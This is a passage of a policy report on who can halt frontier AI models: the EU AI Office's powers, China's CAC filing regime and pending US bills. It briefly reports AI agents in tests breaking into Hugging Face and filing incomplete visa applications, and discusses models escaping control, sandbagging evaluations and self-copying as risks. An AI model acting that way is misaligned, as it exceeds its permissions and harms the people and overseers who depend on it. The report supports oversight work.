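On October 4 Trump created a task force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Its name, the Super Intelligence Force, follows his instruction that officials call AI "super intelligence". The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations (MeriTalk, 2026), so they are due around February 1, 2027. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, which again gives an intelligence official a central role in AI oversight.

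Clayton said on October 17 that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that developers are responsible for what their products do. His main stated priority is a system for reporting incidents, and he is considering making reports mandatory. He gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Mandatory reports would give the government information it now gets mostly when companies choose to share it, but they wouldn't determine who may halt a model, on what evidence, or how its developer could release it again.

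The president could settle some of this himself, for instance by publishing the review criteria or by making BIS wait for a finding from CAISI. A later president could undo such changes just as easily. Only Congress can create the clear legal authority that the June letter lacked or restore the judicial review that the export statute removes.

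## The European Commission's AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, under a kind of law that Congress has yet to pass. The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes laws, enforces many of them and negotiates trade agreements for the 27 member countries. For AI models it relies on a specialist unit, the AI Office, which it created by its own decision in January 2024.

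The Office is partly a new AI agency, with new staff and a new mission, and partly an existing regulator, because it has no legal existence separate from the Commission. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, defines the Office as "the Commission's function" of supervising AI and says that every mention of the Office means the Commission (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*). The Office's specialists can investigate a model, but the power to halt one legally belongs to the Commission, whose 27 members are politicians nominated by national governments.

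### Release without permission

A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model in the EU, but it does have duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

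The European Commission explains in its FAQ that developers must notify it when they know they are building one of these models. The Office should therefore hear about a frontier model before the public does, but if the Office does nothing, the model goes on sale.

Most leading developers have promised to meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show compliance another way.

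The Commission's powers have two gaps. First, models already on the market before August 2025 don't come under full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Second, a passage in the Act's preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep Dive into the AI Act Part 7* (2024), excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The Act may therefore not have covered the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face breach.

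### From an alert to a recall

If a model already on sale turns out to be capable of breaking into the control systems of power stations, the Act provides four steps towards a halt. The Commission publishes the official text of each step.

The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, can send an alert under *Article 90* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that this takes a simple majority of members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can open an inquiry without one.

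The Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer under Article 91. It sets the deadline and can fine a company that sends incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk. The procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give evaluators unusually deep access. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to train a model to pass the tests.

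Finally, under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. Before making the request, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This is more orderly than the private negotiations that brought back Claude Fable 5, because the developer knows which commitments it must keep.

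The Act is less clear about how much evidence a recall requires. The Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act lets the Commission take a model off the market on weaker evidence than it needs to order a safeguard. EU courts would probably not accept that, since they expect stronger justification for harsher measures.

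A recall would also apply only in the EU. Withdrawing the model there would remove most of the risk if the danger is that it misleads or harms its European users. A recall would avert much less harm if the danger is cyberattacks, because a criminal elsewhere could still use the model against European power stations. It could still have an effect outside the EU if the developer fixed the model for everyone in order to return to the European market.

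### An urgent halt

None of these articles sets a deadline for the Commission's decision, so an ordinary case could take months or years. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can act much faster by ordering interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission can in effect temporarily halt a release even though it doesn't approve releases.

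The Commission can use this power only against a developer that appears to have broken the rules. If a company had done everything the Act requires and its model still proved dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

The legal basis may also be weak. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act in particular as its authority, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on procedures for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the European Parliament and the member countries never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only describes how to do so quickly. The Commission has not used the power, so no developer has had reason to test it in court.

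### Fines and judicial review

*Article 101* caps fines for model developers at 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The procedural rules limit the reply to 50 pages, not counting annexes. They also give the Commission five years from the offence to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

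The largest fine, three percent of a year's worldwide turnover, equals about eleven days' revenue. For a company that made a fifth of its sales in the EU, that would be about 55 days of European revenue. If the company expected a longer halt, it could in theory save money by refusing to withdraw its model. Few large companies would openly defy the Commission, which also regulates much of the rest of their business, but the fine alone may not make them comply.

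Companies can challenge the Commission in the EU courts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For other decisions, including a recall, the courts can examine whether the Commission had the legal power to act, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons. On technical questions they usually look only for obvious errors. A lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision unless a judge orders it, so a recalled model would normally stay off the market while the case continued. Court review still gives companies much stronger protection than American developers have against an export-control order.

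### Who does the testing

A Commission official told Soares that the Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety team range from 37 to just over 40. The team is slightly larger than CAISI, but unlike CAISI, the AI Office can demand access to a model and use what it finds to justify a halt.

The team has had trouble with hiring and leadership. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reports that the team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who then took over, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but no direct background in AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes the slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't match what AI companies offer.

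The Office has nevertheless attracted some good specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office hired 27 technology specialists in two early rounds, and that the safety team's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a reply to the European Parliament that most of the team had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

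The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement, but Soares notes that hiring them depends on the 2027 EU budget. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for an enforcement team of 160 by 2030. Developers don't pay for their own supervision, so the Office doesn't depend on industry fees as the FDA does. Its growth depends instead on the governments and members of parliament who agree the EU budget.

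The Commission can fill some of the gaps by appointing outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, either from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months, but the rules don't require it to reject them for such ties. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the Commission publishes the ties, because excluding everyone who has them could rule out some of the most experienced testers, such as METR and Redwood Research, which have worked with OpenAI.

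The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it will rely more on what companies report about themselves.

### Four months of questions

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or talked informally with the Office.

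The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen told news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control and becoming harder to monitor. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions no formal alert from that meeting.

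In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

As of early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had not restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under the Act, or announced a fine against a model developer. Four months is more than twice as long as the median leading model keeps its lead. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours.

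Some of the Commission's supporters think this is too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use every available power, up to removing models from the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

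The lack of a halt doesn't prove that the Office is weak, though. The best-known incidents happened during tests, which the Act may not cover, and recalling a released model would not necessarily have prevented another incident. The companies had also been fairly open with the Commission. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that both companies had reported their incidents before the public learned of them. The Office has said all along that it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Outsiders can't judge whether the companies' answers revealed a danger that justified a halt, because the Commission hasn't published them.

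Critics also disagree about what the small team should do first. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not put all its effort into cybersecurity and loss of control, because the Act covers many other harms. Touzet's approach makes more sense for a power to halt frontier models, since a team of about 40 can't test every model in depth. But a regulator with a mandate as broad as the one Lázaro Cabrera describes can end up with too few people for its most technical task.

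### The Commission's other interests

The Commission has better formal protection from governments than most American regulators do. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any country, and national leaders can't dismiss a commissioner over a decision they dislike. The European Parliament can remove the whole Commission, but only with a two-thirds majority of the votes cast.

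The harder problem is that the Commission's jobs can conflict. It describes the AI Office as both enforcer of the Act and promoter of European AI. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) places enforcement within a wider strategy to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. An American developer could reasonably suspect that a halt on its model was partly meant to help a European competitor such as Mistral.

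Trade pressure could instead discourage the Office from halting a model. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business. The officials who would have to halt an American model work for the Commission, which also negotiates tariffs with the United States. They could therefore face pressure to wait even if they had good evidence against a model.

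The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite the risk of a trade dispute. It is limited evidence about AI, because Google could pay and keep operating, while a recall would take an American product away from millions of Europeans. The New York Times, which Uuk cites, reported in September that von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so might cause economic and geopolitical harm. A political executive can reasonably consider that risk when it makes policy, but the risk should have little influence on a decision about whether one model is dangerous.

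### Would a separate agency do better?

A separate European AI agency could keep the decision further from the trade negotiators. Its director would have a single mission and could more easily tell the public when politicians had ignored a technical warning. However, the agency would not automatically solve the staffing problem, because EU agencies generally use the Commission's pay scales.

The Commission also has advantages that a new body would take years to acquire. It already enforces the EU's laws on online platforms and digital competition, so it knows many of the companies and can use those laws alongside its AI powers. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used its platform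 law to question Apple, Google and Meta about apps that make such images. A stand-alone AI agency would have had to ask another regulator to do that.

Recent EU legislation has kept the power in the Commission. Amendments passed in 2026 concentrated enforcement for general-purpose models in its AI Office, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. There is also a constitutional reason for caution about agencies, because the Court of Justice ruled in *Meroni* (1958) that European institutions could not hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. That is partly why the European Medicines Agency evaluates new drugs but the Commission formally approves them.

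The rule allows an agency to hold a narrow emergency power. In 2014 the court upheld a law that let the EU's financial-markets agency ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, because the law set precise conditions for a ban. The EU's aviation agency used an emergency power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A European AI agency could probably have a similar power if the law listed the dangers that justified a halt and the evidence required, which Article 93 does not currently do.

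## China's internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls what people can see and say online, and since August 2023 it has also cleared AI services before their public launch. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent clearances, counts 1,245 services that had completed the procedure by October 31, 2026. The European Commission can't require approval before a release, so China is the better place to study an existing regulator doing that job.

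### Which services need clearance

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023 (English copy in AGORA). The measures cover companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads them as excluding research and internal use, so they would probably not have covered the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

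A draft from April 2023 would have required a security assessment of every public service. The final measures require one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning those that could influence what people think or bring people together to act. In practice, that includes most public chatbots. The EU singles out models by the computing power used to train them, whereas China considers a service's possible influence on society. A company therefore needs clearance to offer a modest chatbot to a large audience, but not to use a much more capable model only in its own laboratory.

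A company first assesses its own service, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's national office completes the filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" rule, under which the company must also file its algorithm with the national office.

An app that only calls a model someone else has cleared needs a simpler registration with the local office, and 955 apps and functions had completed one by the end of October. A company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy must make a full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by AppInChina, which sells help with the process. Both kinds of service must display the name and number of the cleared model.

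A covered service can't lawfully launch until the CAC has completed the filing, so the procedure works as pre-market approval, even though the word "filing" suggests that the company merely informs the regulator. The count of 1,245 refers to services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that this is not the number of models or companies.

### A test with 31 risks

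The assessment has had a detailed technical basis since early 2024, when China's cybersecurity standards committee published basic requirements. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says they set a clear standard for the assessment. A national standard based on them took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally voluntary, but its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks in five groups.

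| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
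| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

To test a new chatbot, the company compiles at least 2,000 questions that might provoke unsafe answers and updates them at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for software to judge. Both times, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

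Another test measures refusals. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer. The second sample comes from a bank that includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by blocking every political topic. Testing both is sensible because a regulator that measured only unsafe answers would reward models that refuse nearly everything.

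The pass mark is suitable for common, minor harms such as insults, but too low for instructions on making a pathogen. A model that gives an unsafe answer to one question in ten can pass. If the failures are independent, someone who asks ten such questions has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also testing companies' models directly, using large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

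### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The 31 risks do not include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or a model's escape from human control. A tester could fit some questions about weapons under "endangering national security", terrorism or harm to health. But the test would cover only what the model says, and an AI agent could break into a computer network without producing any forbidden text.

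The standard's computer security rules mostly protect the AI service from attackers. Companies must check their models for hidden backdoors, for instance, and watch for users who try to steal data. Two companion standards cover training data and the people who label it. A 2025 guide to emergencies has a similar emphasis. *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, Mondaq's review of Chinese AI governance that year, lists grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks as examples of incidents serious enough to report.

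Chinese officials know about the other dangers. In September 2025, the same standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses cyberattacks, knowledge of biological and other weapons, and loss of human control. But the framework is guidance and sets no minimum standard that a company must meet before launch.

The closest thing to a binding rule on dangerous abilities has come from the commerce and science ministries rather than the internet regulator. On October 16, 2026, the ministries proposed new export controls on AI. The draft would ban the export of systems with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from isolated test environments and copying themselves, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave keeping AI "under human control"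 as one of the aims, The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The draft therefore covers cyberattacks and some forms of loss of control, but Colville's summary includes nothing comparable on biological weapons. The draft also applies only to exports, so a model too dangerous to export could in principle still be released in China if it passed the CAC's content tests.

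The export draft could also cover open-weight models. The 2023 measures regulate services, so they seem not to cover a developer that only publishes weights for others to download. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would require an export licence for the weights of any model with at least two trillion parameters, at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or a global top-ten ranking on any of several metrics. Weights that are already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule is final.

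Open-source releases would get "automatic" licences, and so far the government seems more interested in gathering information than in delaying releases. Companies have had to register such exports since October 16. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that two leading developers had completed registration by October 22. But Colville notes that the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. As in the United States, officials worried about a model's abilities have turned to export law, which the internet regulator does not administer.

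### How fast the CAC clears services

The CAC now clears far more services per month than it did at first. Cui (2025) gives a total of 64 services cleared by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, and 497 more followed in the first ten months of 2026. The monthly average was therefore about 20 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in 2026. The pace also rose during 2026, from 48 new services in the March notice (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) to 133 in the latest one.

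These figures don't measure how long developers wait. The total would rise if more companies applied, even if each waited as long as before. The CAC's notice doesn't include waiting times, so the evidence comes from a few cases. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on August 31, sixteen days after the measures took effect. An employee of another AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months.

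Apple may have waited much longer. IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that Apple's AI features for Chinese iPhones completed filing on July 8, 2026, under a number that contains the date June 16, 2025. If that date marks the start of the process, clearance took almost 13 months. Apple is not a typical applicant, because it is an American company launching during a technology dispute between the US and Chinese governments.

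A wait of several months could easily be longer than a model stays ahead of its competitors. Updates probably reach the public faster. The standard asks companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. The CAC's latest notice lists only one change to an existing filing in two months, but Chinese developers update their models far more often than that. Unless they file most new versions as new services, many updates must be reaching the public without another CAC review. This keeps the system workable, but the CAC could miss an update that makes a model much more capable.

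### Launching without clearance

Under the 2023 measures, the authorities can warn a company, order it to correct a violation, and suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for not complying.

The CAC relies on other companies for much of its enforcement. The first phase of its 2025 national campaign against the misuse of AI targeted unfiled models, among other violations. Mondaq reports that officials in Shanghai directed 15 large platforms, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping app Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products and unauthorised tools for cloning faces and voices. By June 2025 the platforms had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal material and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline. These totals combine several kinds of violation, so they don't show how many services were stopped for lack of a filing.

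Mondaq finds that local penalties across the country mostly concerned content or missing filings. In June 2025, for example, the Shanghai office summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app for talking to invented characters, because its chats contained vulgar content. Like the tests, these penalties resemble the CAC's older work.

### Party control and the courts

The CAC has no political independence. It is in effect the same organisation as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, and its website lists both as owners. No legal barrier prevents the party leadership from overruling the regulator on whether to stop or approve a service.

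The CAC also relies on the industry for some of its expertise. Some 40 organisations drafted the test standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek, as well as universities, a police research institute and the national computer emergency team. Companies that build models know how to test them, so a standard they helped to write is more likely to be practical, but they also have a reason to prefer tests they can already pass. The standard has no test for cyberattacks, even though the emergency team's specialists in the subject helped to draft it.

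Judicial review is a weak check on the CAC. Chinese law lets a company sue an agency that refuses it a permit or punishes it, but the courts are under party leadership. A developer whose filing is still pending may have no decision to challenge. In July 2021 the CAC had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores, days after the company listed its shares in New York. The app stayed off the stores for about eighteen months, and Didi accepted a fine of about $1.2 billion without going to court. That case concerned data rather than AI, but an AI company would have little reason to expect a better chance of challenging the CAC.

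### Is the system workable?

Developers can work under these rules. The services cleared so far include DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, according to China Daily, and ABC Color reports that more than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June 2026. Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with American leaders that summer, according to The Straits Times. The test has published pass marks, a guide that the American developer of Claude Fable 5 did not have when the Commerce Department halted the model. Small companies can avoid most of the work by building on a cleared model.

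Critics reply that developers must censor their products to get this access. The Straits Times describes an industry "grappling with strict content controls" and a licensing regime. The growth figures also leave out services that companies changed, delayed or never launched because of the rules. CSET argues instead that the stricter parts of the standard may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Both criticisms could be right, since the CAC might enforce the political parts of the test strictly and the rest loosely.

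What the CAC tests for matters more to the choice between an existing regulator and a new agency than how many services it clears. A regulator's mission affects which harms it counts in H in the earlier formula. The CAC counts damage to the national image but not cyberattacks. Other regulators might also judge AI mainly by the harms they already know. The FDA, for example, has experience with medical software but very little with general-purpose models.

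The CAC's history can't show that this always happens. China's leaders want control over political speech, and they would probably have given a new AI agency much the same list of risks. The regulator's old mission matches the party's current wishes, so a single case can't separate their effects. The timing matters too, because in 2023 a chatbot's words were a more obvious danger than its ability to attack a network. In a country where legislators write the list of risks and outsiders can challenge it in court, an existing regulator might have to test for dangers outside its old mission.

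## Bills that give the power to an existing department

At least four bills before Congress in late 2026 would let an existing department keep an AI model off the market. They rely on Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Congress has passed none of them. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress takes office on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

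| Bill | Who can halt a model | Trigger | Who supplies the evidence | When the halt starts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce, and Commerce itself | When the developer receives the order | Commerce, then a federal court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A serious incident | The company, which must report within 15 days | When the department orders it after an incident | Courts, by default |
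| American AI Security Act | Commerce, under rules tied to NSA advice | Any release of a covered model | NSA | Automatically, for 30 to 60 days | Courts, by default |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | A developer's failure to take part in testing | Energy | Automatically | Courts, by default |

The default is review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies unless another statute says otherwise.

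### How Commerce would halt a model under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the bill to a 269-page draft that the pair released in June and later split up, partly because the full draft would have gone to as many as eight committees.

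The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face breach.

The bill keeps the June draft's thresholds for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) and requires the harm to come from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help someone make or release a weapon, including a cyber weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", which a secretary could read very broadly because a risk can be present long before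 any harm occurs.

The definition doesn't settle one of the main arguments of June 2026, when Anthropic said that other public models could do whatever the bypass of Claude Fable 5 made possible. The bill counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But it exempts public information only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model, so the government could answer that being available through GPT-5.5 doesn't count.

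The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, even if models below it become dangerous.

If Commerce learns that a chatbot can plan and run attacks on power stations, the secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.

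The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department reviews its own decision.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making new findings. Every order must state what would end it, and Commerce must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

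Temporary orders can last a long time if they are renewed. The Energy Department can issue 90-day emergency orders on electricity supply. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, it ordered the plant to stay open, and it renewed the order in August and again in November. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for new findings might prevent repeated renewals like these, but only if courts check that the findings are new.

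Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, there might never be a final order to challenge. The halt of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar halt could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. A 45-day halt would last nearly as long as the median leading model stays in the lead.

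After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The court can set aside an order that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judge Corcoran applied this standard in the phenformin case, but Anthropic could not invoke it under export law.

The bill would also forbid the president and every federal agency from restricting a frontier model by any other means because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another halt like the one in June if officials admitted that such a risk was their reason. They could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as use by a foreign military, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

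A smaller gap could discourage the secretary from publishing methods for assessing dangers. Before issuing a final order, Commerce must prepare a technical assessment using its published methods, but only if it has published any that are relevant to the danger.

### Verifiers hired by the companies they judge

Commerce would get much of its information from independent verification organisations, private bodies that it licenses to assess developers. Only "very large" developers would need a verifier, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Commerce could also halt a frontier model trained by a start-up below those figures, but no licensed verifier would have to examine the model first.

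The verifier asks whether, with a company's safety measures in place, its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of each. This test resembles the p × H formula and has the same weakness when the disaster is rare.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must report at least every six months. The leading model could change three or four times between reports, so the bill also requires a new report within seven days if the verifier decides that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. The verifier can't stop a release itself, but it must tell the secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

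Each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. Commerce must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had warned of the fault and the developer failed to fix it. Lawsuits would add little pressure, since victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

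Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. They probably can, but the threat of losing a licence is less convincing as a way to keep them careful, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier could work for years before one exposed it. Even Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

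The system would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. For roughly the first eighteen months, the secretary could have the power to halt models but no verifiers' reports.

### An under secretary without a budget

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security who would do most of the routine work, including writing the rules, receiving incident reports, and licensing and overseeing the verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint this person without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before halting a model but could ignore the advice.

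The bill authorises no money for the under secretary's office and no special pay to attract technical staff. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The June draft would have written CAISI, Commerce's small testing centre, into law and authorised $100 million a year for it through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

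The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. A separate bill from Obernolte would give the centre a legal basis, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it on June 25. Congress could therefore create the power to halt models without funding the people who know how to test them.

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. The revision reportedly adds an Office of AI Security inside Commerce, which could give the under secretary a proper staff. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the bill text by November 26, so the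 office's funding and powers are still uncertain.

### Homeland Security and the kill switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but would first have to consult Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum.

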